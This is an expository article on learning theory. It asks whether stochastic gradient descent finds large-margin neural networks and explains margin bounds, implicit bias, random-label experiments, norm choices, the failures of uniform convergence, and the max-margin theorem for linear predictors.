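# Whether stochastic gradient descent finds large-margin neural networks, and what a proof would require

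## What margin bounds assume and what SGD is known to do

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples whose correct classes are known. The classifier's margin measures how far it is from misclassifying those examples. Margin bounds, which are theorems from statistical learning theory, show that a classifier with a large margin relative to the size of its weights makes few mistakes on new inputs. Whether the standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants, produces classifiers with large margins is a separate mathematical question. Proofs that SGD does so have existed for linear classifiers since 2018, but the question is only partly settled for neural networks.

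### Outputs, labels and margins

In the simplest setting, there are two classes, and each training example consists of an input and a label, +1 or −1. A binary classifier computes one number for each input, called the output, and predicts the label from its sign. A neural network computes the output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The training error is the fraction of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and the test error is its error rate on new examples from the same source.

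Suppose that a network gives these outputs on four training examples:

| Example | Label | Output | Label × output | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| 4 | −1 | −3.0 | 3.0 | 0.049 |

Every output has the same sign as its label, so the training error is zero. Theorists call this separation. The product of label and output is positive exactly when the prediction is right, and its size is the output's distance from zero. The margin is the smallest of these products, here 0.5, and example 2 alone determines it. If the output on example 2 were +0.5, the margin would be −0.5 and the training error would be one in four. With more than two classes, the margin uses the output for the correct class minus the largest output for any other class, instead of the product.

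The last column gives the logistic loss of each example, log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the product of label and output. The average over the four examples is 0.255. Training reduces this loss rather than the number of mistakes because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. Gradient descent computes how the average loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. SGD does the same, but at each step it computes the gradient from a new small random batch, such as examples 1 and 3. Gradient flow is the idealized limit of infinitely small steps. Many theorems start with gradient flow because a smooth curve is easier to analyse than a sequence of jumps.

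The logistic loss never reaches zero. Doubling all four outputs lowers the average from 0.255 to 0.129, although no prediction changes. Many networks can scale their outputs this way because they are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c to the power L. For a plain ReLU network without bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its sums), L is the number of layers. So once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) points out that the loss can approach zero only if the weights grow without bound, while the predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, meaning the vector of all weights divided by its length.

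This makes the raw margin useless as a measure of quality. If the network above has two layers and its weights are multiplied by ten, its outputs grow a hundredfold and the margin goes from 0.5 to 50, but the classifier doesn't change. A bound that shrank as the raw margin grew would therefore be false, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls normalization critical for this reason. The normalized margin divides the margin by a power of the size of the weights. If the length of the weights was 2 before the rescaling, the normalized margin was 0.5 / 2² = 0.125, and afterward it is still 50 / 20² = 0.125. The maximum margin is the largest normalized margin that any weights of the given network can reach on the training set. A near-maximum margin falls short of it by only a small fraction.

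### Why a perfect fit explains little

Networks in practice are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples, often many more. Such a network can reach zero training error in many ways, and zero training error by itself gives almost no information about test error. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016; conference publication 2017) demonstrated this experimentally.

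They took two standard image collections, CIFAR10 (50,000 training images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes), and replaced every training label with a random one. Nothing then connected image and label, so there was nothing to learn. They trained the same networks with SGD on the true and on the random labels, without retuning the training settings. These are their results with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, the usual aids against overfitting, all switched off:

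| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | true | 100.0% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR10 | true | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR10 | random | 100.0% | 10.48% |
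| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor, and the networks also fitted images of pure noise. The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each CIFAR10 training image. Zhang and colleagues proved that there is a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each, so roughly 102,000 weights are enough for the 50,000 cropped CIFAR10 images.

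Classical theory explains low test error by uniform convergence, a guarantee that training and test error are close for all predictors in a class at once. The guarantee weakens as the class becomes more flexible. One measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best predictor in the class can match coin-flip labels on the training inputs, on average. A class that can match any labels scores about 1, and the guarantee then places no useful limit on test error. Zhang and colleagues expect the networks in common use to score about 1, based on the random-label experiment.

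SGD can find networks that fit random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that, for this reason, we can't account for generalization by assuming that SGD reaches only a small and simple part of what the architecture can express. The usual methods for reducing overfitting don't account for it either, because networks also generalize without them. With random cropping and weight decay, the small Inception network had a test accuracy of 89.05% on CIFAR10, against 85.75% without them. On ImageNet the difference was larger, 77.84% against 59.80%, but 59.80% is still some six hundred times better than chance.

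Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a remark by Mikhail Belkin that the experiment does not yet rule out classical bounds that depend on the data, such as margin bounds. A network that fits random labels may do so with a very small margin, and a margin bound can then be looser for that network than for one that fits true labels.

Researchers still use random labels to study memorization. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) tests whether networks that memorize the same random labels also agree on images outside the training set, and *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses random labels to gauge memorization layer by layer.

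### Implicit bias as the proposed answer

When many settings of the weights fit the training data but only some do well on new inputs, how well the network does depends on which one the training method finds. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, even though the loss does not favor them.

Zhang and colleagues gave an example that one can check by hand. A linear predictor has two weights and is trained on one input, (1, 1), with target 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (10, −8) all fit perfectly, but on the new input (1, 0) they give 1, 2 and 10. If SGD starts at (0, 0) with a squared-error loss, every update adds a multiple of the training input, so the two weights stay equal. The only equal pair that fits is (1, 1), which is also the shortest solution. The argument extends to any number of examples if the inputs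 are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples. The weights remain a linear combination of the training inputs, and the only such combination that fits is the shortest solution.

A small norm does not guarantee a low test error, however. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found a minimum-norm solution with a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. An implicit bias explains good performance only if a theorem links the preferred property to test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues' main complaint about the literature is that many accounts call the preferred solutions simple and rely on that word to imply the link.

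Margins are worth studying because such theorems exist for them, and because the logistic loss gives some reason to expect a bias towards large margins. The loss weights each example's gradient by 1 / (1 + e^q). For the four examples above, this factor is 0.38 for example 2 and 0.05 for example 4. When all the outputs double, the factors become 0.27 and 0.0025. As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest q, which determine the margin. Soudry and colleagues proved this bias for linear predictors in 2018.

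Some papers question whether the training method explains why neural networks generalize. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces harmless overfitting in simple linear models and explains it with decades-old theory. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites studies in which implicit bias did not improve test performance. The strongest challenge comes from Madhow and Wang (2026), who in *Deep lifts* study an impractical learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all bounded settings that fit the data. If a small network of width w and depth d could have produced the labels, the error of a random pick in a large network of width W and depth D is at most w·d·W·D / n, up to logarithmic factors. The large network has on the order of W²·D weights, so this bound is much better than one based on counting weights.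 It holds because a small network can be embedded in a large one in an enormous number of ways, and these good solutions make up most of the volume of weight settings that fit the data.

An earlier experiment, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), compared networks trained by SGD with random networks that fit the data, and found that both SGD and the architecture play a role. Increasing width improved the SGD solutions but made little difference to the random ones. The margins of the SGD solutions, normalized by a measure of the network's sensitivity to its input, also grew with width. This is evidence that a bias of SGD towards large margins is part of the explanation, though probably not all of it.

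### What a margin bound leaves open

Under a margin bound, with high probability over the draw of the training set, every network in the class has test error at most the fraction of training examples it fails to classify correctly by at least a chosen margin, plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the size of the weights and shrinks as the margin or the number of examples increases. If a network classifies every training example correctly with a margin that is large relative to the size of its weights, the first term is zero and the penalty is small.

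Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved an influential bound of this type and tested whether its central quantity tracks the difficulty of the learning task. They trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR10 using plain SGD without regularization, once with true labels and once with random labels. The raw training margins were similar in the two cases. After division by a measure of the size of the weights, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones, as expected if this quantity tracks difficulty.

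The theorem, however, concerns networks that have large margins, regardless of how they were obtained, and does not show that training produces them. Bartlett and colleagues list this gap among their open problems, writing that nobody had yet shown that SGD on ordinary networks "returns large margin predictors". They add that SGD may also return predictors that behave well in other ways.

Saying that SGD finds large-margin networks involves two separate claims. One is that SGD comes close to the maximum margin, which concerns the training method. The other is that the maximum margin is itself large, which depends on the data and the architecture. With random labels, even a perfect optimizer would end with a small normalized margin, because no larger one exists. A proof about SGD can establish that it comes close to the maximum margin, but concluding that test error is low also requires data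 that allow a large margin and a bound tight enough to be informative. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, call a bound vacuous when it permits an error above 100%, since that holds for any classifier. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that margin bounds are typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

### The steps of a proof

Someone who sets out to close the gap, or to judge a claim to have closed it, has six things to show.

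1. **A margin that a bound can use.** The normalized margin depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Bartlett and colleagues multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, while most theorems about training use the Euclidean length of all the weights taken together. The proof has to control a margin that also appears in a bound, and the margin has to be large enough for the bound to be informative.

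2. **Separation.** SGD must first classify every training example correctly. Much of the theory takes this for granted. Schechtman and Schreuder, for instance, assume that the normalized margin eventually stays above some positive number.

3. **Convergence to a direction.** Since the weights grow without end, only their direction can settle. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that any direction in which the weights of a homogeneous network settle is a stationary direction, one that meets the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximizing the normalized margin. Their result covers gradient flow and, for smooth networks, gradient descent. Schechtman and Schreuder extended it to SGD on ReLU networks, with the conclusion that the direction approaches the set of stationary directions.

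4. **A large margin in that direction.** A maximum must meet the first-order conditions, but so can a poor solution, much as a function can have zero slope at a point that is not its peak. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, constructed a training set on which gradient flow in a two-layer ReLU network, from a random start, has a positive probability of heading for a stationary direction that is not even a local maximum of the margin.

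5. **Arrival within real training time.** Limits as training goes on forever may say little about a network that somebody trained for a week. Even for linear predictors, according to Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks only like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. At that rate, halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million.

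6. **Validity for real optimizers and networks.** Networks with bias terms or residual connections (paths that let a signal skip a layer) are in general not homogeneous, and practitioners often use Adam or Muon in place of plain SGD. A different optimizer can favour a different margin. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2026), in *Flavors of Margin*, show that for steepest-descent methods with infinitely small steps the margin that grows after separation depends on the algorithm. In the case of Adam, *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that it depends on the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the step size changes during training. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) studies when Muon loses the bias that earlier work had proved for it.

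## Choosing the margin to prove, and how large it must be

A theorem about SGD has to name the quantity that SGD makes large, and the choice decides whether anything about test error follows. Most theorems about training use the same quantity. Write all the weights of a network as one vector θ, let ‖θ‖ be its Euclidean length, and suppose that the network is homogeneous of degree L. Then

normalized margin = (smallest value of label × output over the training examples) / ‖θ‖^L

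The raw margin is useless because rescaling the weights changes it. Dividing by ‖θ‖^L removes this effect, but so does dividing by other measures of the weights' size, and the known bounds for networks use different ones. Linear classifiers have only one layer, so this question does not come up, and they are the easiest case for seeing how much margin a bound needs.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier has a single weight vector w and the output w·x. If w has length 1, then label × output is the distance by which the input lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, so the normalized margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose that no input is longer than R, and fix some γ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every w of length 1 satisfies

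test error ≤ (share of training examples with label × output below γ) + 2R / (γ√n) + 3·√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The last term is an allowance for an unlucky training set. The middle term is the penalty, and it follows from a general lemma that Bartlett and colleagues also use for networks. Under the lemma, the penalty is twice the Rademacher complexity of the class after replacing each output with a loss that falls in a straight line from 1 at margin zero to 0 at margin γ. That line has slope 1/γ, which is how γ enters the penalty. The rest of the penalty depends on how well a w of length 1 can match n coin-flip labels. The best w points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coin-flip sign. Terms with random signs mostly cancel, so this sum has an average length of at most R√n, and dividing by n gives R/√n.

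With n = 10,000 and γ/R = 0.1, the penalty is 2 / (0.1 × 100) = 0.2. The allowance at δ = 0.01 adds 0.05, so a classifier that clears the margin on every training example has a test error of at most 25%. With γ/R = 0.01, the penalty is 2, which makes the bound vacuous, and reducing the penalty to 0.2 takes a million examples. The formula does not include the number of weights.

A sharper bound exists when few training examples fall short of the margin. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, settled how the test error of a linear classifier can depend on its margin. If every training example clears γ and the inputs have length at most 1, their bound is

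test error ≤ c · ( ln(e·γ²n) / (γ²n) + ln(e/δ) / n )

for some constant c that does not depend on the data. For γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, γ²n is 100 and the first fraction is 0.056. The penalty now shrinks almost like 1/n instead of 1/√n, so halving it takes a little over twice the data rather than four times. At γ = 0.01 the fraction is 1, and the theorem does not cover smaller margins at that sample size.

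The proof also gives some intuition for why the bound does not depend on the number of weights. A random linear map from the original space into k dimensions changes w·x by less than a fixed fraction of γ on most examples, provided that k is somewhat larger than 1/γ². The mapped w can then be rounded to one of about e^(ck) grid points, so a finite list of classifiers replaces the infinite family, and the list is shorter when the margin is larger. A classifier with margin 0.1 behaves as though it had at most a few hundred dimensions, up to constants and logarithms, however many it actually has.

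Larsen and Schalburg's bound cannot be improved using the margin alone, because it matches a lower bound that Grønlund and colleagues proved in 2020. For margins between roughly 1/√n and a constant, there are data distributions on which, with constant probability, some classifier has that margin and still makes as many errors as the upper bound allows, up to a constant factor. So γ/R has to be well above 1/√n for the margin alone to guarantee low error. A proof of a better bound must also use some other fact about the data or the classifier.

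### Measuring the size of a network's weights

A network has one weight matrix per layer, A₁ to A_L, and a bound has to combine their sizes.

Bartlett and colleagues use the spectral norm ‖A‖ of each layer's matrix as its stretching factor and multiply these norms across the layers. The product limits how fast the output can change as the input moves. In a binary network, as in the linear case, the margin divided by this product is therefore a distance, and an input must move at least that far before its predicted label flips. When Bartlett and colleagues added noise to the 100 CIFAR10 images with the lowest margins, 5.86% of the labels flipped, compared with 0.04% for images with high margins. During training, the product of spectral norms also rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, while the Euclidean norm of the weights did not.

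However, the spectral product is not enough by itself. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) proves that the Rademacher complexity can grow with the square root of the width when only the spectral norms are constrained. Accordingly, Bartlett and colleagues multiply the product by a correction factor that sums a measure of how spread out each layer's matrix is.

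Golowich and colleagues instead use the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For networks with ReLU layers and inputs of length at most R, they bound the Rademacher complexity by

R · (√(2·ln 2·L) + 1) · ‖A₁‖_F · … · ‖A_L‖_F / √n

The width does not appear in the bound, and the constants are explicit and small. Earlier proofs removed one layer at a time and gained a factor of 2 for each ReLU, which gave 2^L. Golowich and colleagues remove the layers inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end, which turns 2^L into a term of order L and, after tuning, √L.

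The Frobenius norm's weakness is that it counts every direction in which a layer acts. If a layer has rank r (its outputs fill only r dimensions) and stretches each of those directions by exactly 1, its spectral norm is 1 and its Frobenius norm is √r. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, note that the number of examples the bound requires then grows like r^L, so it requires 100,000 times as many examples for five layers of rank 10 as for five layers of rank 1. Golowich and colleagues themselves call the assumption of bounded norm products quite restrictive in practice, because Frobenius norms of 2 in every layer give a factor of 2^L.

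Either bound can be the smaller one, depending on the network. In a network with three layers of width 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the weight-dependent factor is about 520 for Bartlett and colleagues' bound and about 1,700 for Golowich and colleagues' if every layer is a rotation. If every layer instead has rank 1, spectral norm 1 and rows of equal length, the factors are about 52 and 1.7, respectively.

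Ledent and colleagues make their bound depend directly on rank by using Schatten quasi-norms, which add up the p-th powers of a matrix's singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions). At p = 2 the sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the rank. The bound holds for all choices of p at once, so one can choose the best p for each layer. For small p, the exponent on the product of spectral norms is close to zero, and the bound requires on the order of W·r·L² examples for L layers of width W and rank r. For five layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, that is 250,000 examples, against about 25 million if one counts all the weights in the same way.

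*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) makes a related improvement in a different way. PAC-Bayesian bounds depend on how much one can randomly perturb the weights before the outputs change. Perturbations can change the outputs only through a subspace whose dimension is at most the number of classes K, and using this fact in the proof replaces the squared width in the complexity term with K.

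To use a rank-based bound, one has to show that SGD finds low-rank weights, which is different from showing that it finds a large margin. The two are connected in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU. Ledent and colleagues cite a theorem that when a matrix A is written as a product of L layers, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is L times the sum of A's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. For large L, that sum of powers is close to the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank of A. A deep linear network with a large margin for its weight length therefore tends to have low rank. With ReLU layers, similar results hold only under specific conditions.

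### From the weight vector to the bound

Theorems about training control the margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, and the simplest width-free bound uses the margin divided by the product of Frobenius norms. The inequality between the arithmetic and the geometric mean connects them. The squared length of the weight vector is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms, and the geometric mean of L nonnegative numbers is at most their average, so

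(‖A₁‖_F² · … · ‖A_L‖_F²)^(1/L) ≤ (‖A₁‖_F² + … + ‖A_L‖_F²) / L = ‖θ‖² / L

Raising both sides to the power L/2 gives

‖A₁‖_F · … · ‖A_L‖_F ≤ ‖θ‖^L / L^(L/2)

and dividing a positive margin by each side gives

margin / (product of Frobenius norms) ≥ L^(L/2) × normalized margin

The two sides are equal when all layers have the same Frobenius norm. In a ReLU network without bias terms, one can always equalize the norms by multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing another by it, which leaves the outputs unchanged. The largest possible values of the two margins therefore differ by exactly the factor L^(L/2), and a network whose normalized margin is near the maximum also has a near-maximum margin in the Frobenius sense.

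A lower bound on the normalized margin can thus be used directly in Golowich and colleagues' bound. The next table gives the normalized margin needed for a penalty of 0.2 when n = 10,000, the inputs have length at most 1, and every training example has at least that margin.

| Layers L | L^(L/2) | Margin / Frobenius product needed | Normalized margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
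| 3 | 5.2 | 0.30 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 56 | 0.36 | 0.0065 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.47 | 0.0000047 |

The numbers in the last column shrink only because ‖θ‖^L grows quickly with L, so normalized margins can't be meaningfully compared across depths. The third column is more useful. With inputs of length 1, a network's output can't exceed the product of its Frobenius norms, so the ratio is at most 1. The bound becomes informative only for networks that reach a quarter to a half of that maximum on every training example.

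Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, combined the same ingredients into a bound that depends on depth and normalized margin but not on width. They also proved that when a penalty on the squared weights is added to the logistic loss, the normalized margin of the minimizer approaches the maximum as the penalty's coefficient goes to zero. An optimizer may not find this minimizer. Widening the network cannot lower the maximum margin, so it cannot worsen the bound at the minimizer.

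The same paper gives an example where the data suit the bound. Each input has d coordinates. One of the first two is +1 or −1 and the other is 0, and the label depends on which of them is nonzero. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random ±1 values, independent of the label. Four ReLU units suffice to classify every input correctly with output +1 or −1. In that network each of the two layers has Frobenius norm 2, so the margin divided by the product of the norms is 1/4. The inputs have length √(d − 1), and Golowich and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of about 21·√((d − 1)/n).

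The dependence on d and n agrees with Wei and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the error by a constant times √(d/n). They prove that a kernel method, which fits a linear classifier on top of the network's random initial features, needs on the order of d² examples. But the constant is so large that the penalty falls below 0.2 only when n exceeds about 11,000(d − 1), even though four hidden units solve the problem exactly.

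### Bounds that grow with more data

A loose bound could still be useful if its predicted error followed the true error as the training set grew, as Valle-Pérez and Louis ask of any theory of generalization. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that margin bounds can fail this requirement badly.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks, with five layers and 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST training sets of different sizes n. They used SGD with one example per batch and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a raw margin of at least 10, so that runs with different n would be comparable. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At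 these rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error by a factor of 3.3 and raises the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that the problem is uniform convergence itself, not just the choice of norm. Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, which is the label times a fixed vector of length 2/√n, and a noise part of length about √32 ≈ 5.7, spread over D random Gaussian coordinates with D much larger than n. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient ascent step on label × output per example, with a step size of 1. The final weights are therefore the sum of label × input over the training set.

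On a training example, the signal part of this classifier contributes 4 to label × output. The example's own noise, which the weights have stored, contributes about 32, and the stored noise of the other examples nearly cancels, so label × output is about 36. On a fresh example only the 4 remains, because fresh noise hardly correlates with any stored noise, and the prediction is still right. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example while the signals and labels stay the same, label × output becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all of these examples wrong.

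Uniform convergence fails here because Gaussian noise is symmetric, which makes the reversed training set exactly as likely a draw as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of training sets, but it must hold for every remaining set paired with every classifier trained on any remaining set. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all training sets remain along with their reversed partners. A classifier trained on one of these sets has nearly 0 error on the population but 100% error on the reversed set. The bound on the gap between these two errors therefore can't be much below 100%, even for the class containing only the classifiers this training method produces, all of which generalize well.

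The margin bound for linear classifiers leads to the same conclusion on this example. The weights have length 6√n, the raw margin is 36 and R is about 5.7, so the penalty is about 1.9 for every n. The ratio γ/R is about 1.06/√n, which is about the smallest value to which Larsen and Schalburg's theorem applies.

For a neural network, Nagarajan and Kolter's evidence is experimental. They placed two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and used SGD to train a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,000 and 65,000 points. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. This gives a training set as likely as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it.

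The theorem covers only two-sided uniform convergence, which requires training and test error to be close in both directions, but a guarantee of low test error only requires that test error not be much higher than training error. Nagarajan and Kolter's claim also excludes training with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

### Where only a near-maximum margin helps

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, studied nearly the same linear problem and settled the open question about one-sided bounds. They also proved generalization for it, under a margin requirement stricter than "large".

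In their linear setting, each input is the label times a signal vector μ of length 1, plus noise that is perpendicular to μ, has length about σ√d and points in a random direction in d dimensions. The behaviour depends on one signal-to-noise number,

κ = n / (d·σ²)

and on d being at least a constant multiple of n. (Nagarajan and Kolter's example corresponds to κ = 1/8.) For any fixed κ above 0, and with d/n large enough, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum has low test error when σ is small. For κ below 1, however, uniform convergence bounds are vacuous, including one-sided ones. Between 0 and 1, then, near-maximum margins generalize and the classical tools cannot show it.

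The authors' heuristic makes the mechanism visible with actual numbers. The calculation that follows is an approximation that uses it. Take d = 100n and σ² = 0.04, so that κ = 1/4. Two directions matter:

- The signal direction μ gives every training example the margin 1.
- The memorizing direction is the sum of label × noise over the training set, scaled to length 1. It has the margin √(d·σ²/n) = √4 = 2, because each example's noise lines up with its own copy in the sum.

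The best combination weights the two directions in proportion to their margins, with 0.447 on the signal and 0.894 on the memorizing direction. Its margin is 0.447 × 1 + 0.894 × 2 = 2.236. On a new example, the signal still contributes 0.447, but the memorizing direction contributes only random noise with standard deviation 0.894 × 0.2 = 0.179. An error requires noise of 2.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

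| Classifier of length 1 | Margin | Share of maximum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Best mixture with the sign of its signal part flipped | 1.342 | 60% | about 99% |
| Memorizing direction only | 2 | 89% | 50% |
| Best mixture | 2.236 | 100% | about 0.6% |

The test error does not fall steadily as the margin rises. The perfect classifier has the smallest margin of the four, and one with 89% of the maximum does no better than chance. A classifier needs some of the signal to get a margin above 2, so a near-maximum margin is evidence of generalization but a merely large one is not. The margin must be quite close to the maximum, because by the same approximation, mixtures with 97.7% of it can have a test error of 10%, and those with 98.9% can have 5%.

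Glasgow and colleagues' formal theorem has the same form as this calculation but much weaker constants. It bounds the test error by e^(−n/(36dσ⁴)) plus a term that vanishes for large n. At these numbers the exponential is about 84%, so the bound is weak, but it becomes strong when σ is much smaller.

The example also shows why bounds that are polynomial in 1/margin stay weak whatever their constant. Suppose a bound has the form G/γ^p, with p fixed, and holds whether the signal points along μ or −μ, since the direction isn't known in advance. The bound must then cover the flipped mixture, which is the classifier that training would produce if the signal pointed the other way. That classifier has 60% of the maximum margin and about 99% test error, so G must be large enough to allow for it. At the maximum margin, the bound is therefore at least about 0.99 × 0.6^p, or roughly 60% for p = 1 and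 36% for p = 2, while the true error is 0.6%. The standard linear bound is even weaker because the inputs have length about 2√n, which makes its penalty about 1.8 for every n.

Regularization would not help here either. The memorizing component reaches a given margin with smaller weights than the signal does, so penalizing large weights favours it. Glasgow and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of data, and when n is much larger than d, uniform convergence works as usual.

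They proved a similar pattern for one kind of network. The data form four clusters around μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, with label +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, so that no linear classifier can separate them. The network has two layers. Its second-layer weights are fixed, and its activation is the ReLU raised to a power h between 1 and 2. With κ defined as before, uniform convergence fails below κ = 4. Near-maximum margins generalize above a lower threshold, whose defining equation simplifies to

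κ = 2^(1 + 2/h) − 4

For h = 1.5 this is about 1.04. Below the threshold, some near-maximum classifiers have a test error of 50%, so even the maximum margin does not guarantee a lower error. At h = 1, the ordinary ReLU, the two thresholds coincide at 4.

These settings are narrow. The labels contain no errors, the noise is perpendicular to the signal, the dimension has to exceed the number of examples by a constant factor, and the network result excludes the plain ReLU and applies only when one layer is trained. Glasgow and colleagues also did not show that gradient descent reaches a near-maximum margin in the network, and they list the case where it does not as an open direction. Even so, the results in these settings refute the general claim that a constant fraction of the maximum margin always suffices for low test error.

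In the linear setting, a weaker condition suffices if the proof also uses a fact about the training method. Gradient descent and SGD, when started at zero, always produce a weighted sum of the training inputs. Glasgow and colleagues proved that such a classifier has low test error whenever its average margin over the training examples is of the same order as the maximum margin, even if its smallest margin is not. The restriction to weighted sums rules out the bad classifiers in the table. Every training input contains both signal and noise, so a sum that stores the noise with the right signs also picks up the signal.

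### Three targets for a proof

The most direct target is a margin above a fixed size. For a linear classifier, γ/R ≥ 10/√n on every training example gives a penalty of at most 0.2. The table of Frobenius products gives the condition for a network. This target requires no assumption about the data distribution, and the optimizer may stop far from the maximum margin. But the data and the architecture must permit a margin of the required size, and trained networks usually have smaller margins.

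A proof can aim for a near-maximum margin on any training set that the network can separate, and such a margin can give low test error even where every classical bound is vacuous. But this target requires a separate theorem for each kind of data, and the margin must be close to the maximum. Although proving that an optimizer reaches half of the maximum margin would be a considerable achievement in non-convex optimization, it would imply nothing about test error in Glasgow and colleagues' settings.

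The weakest target is to prove that SGD reaches a stationary direction, with no claim about how its margin compares with the maximum. For neural networks, this alone gives no bound on test error. One must also show that, for the data at hand, all the stationary directions, or all those that SGD is likely to reach, classify new examples well. For linear predictors, the maximum-margin direction is the only stationary one, so proving that SGD reaches a stationary direction also proves that it reaches a near-maximum margin.

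## The solved case of linear predictors

The proof is complete for linear predictors. If some linear predictor classifies the whole training set correctly, SGD finds one that does, and the direction of its weights converges to the one with the maximum margin. The theorems also show that this convergence is extremely slow, and several recent papers examine whether reaching the limit is desirable. Much of the work on neural networks follows the same line of argument, so it matters which steps depend on linearity.

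### The theorem for gradient descent

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017; conference publication 2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the central result for gradient descent on the full training set. Let z stand for an example's input multiplied by its label, so that label × output is w·z. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Some weight vector w separates the training set, meaning that w·z > 0 for every example.
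- The loss is a smooth, positive function that falls toward zero as w·z grows, and its slope eventually shrinks like e^(−w·z). The logistic loss meets this condition.
- The step size is constant and smaller than 2/(βσ²). Here β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and σ is the largest factor by which the matrix of all the z's can stretch a vector.

Then, from any starting point, the weights after t steps are

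w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that satisfies ŵ·z ≥ 1 for every training example. The remainder ρ(t) grows at most like ln ln t, and for almost every training set it stays bounded. The first term therefore wins, and w(t)/‖w(t)‖ approaches ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

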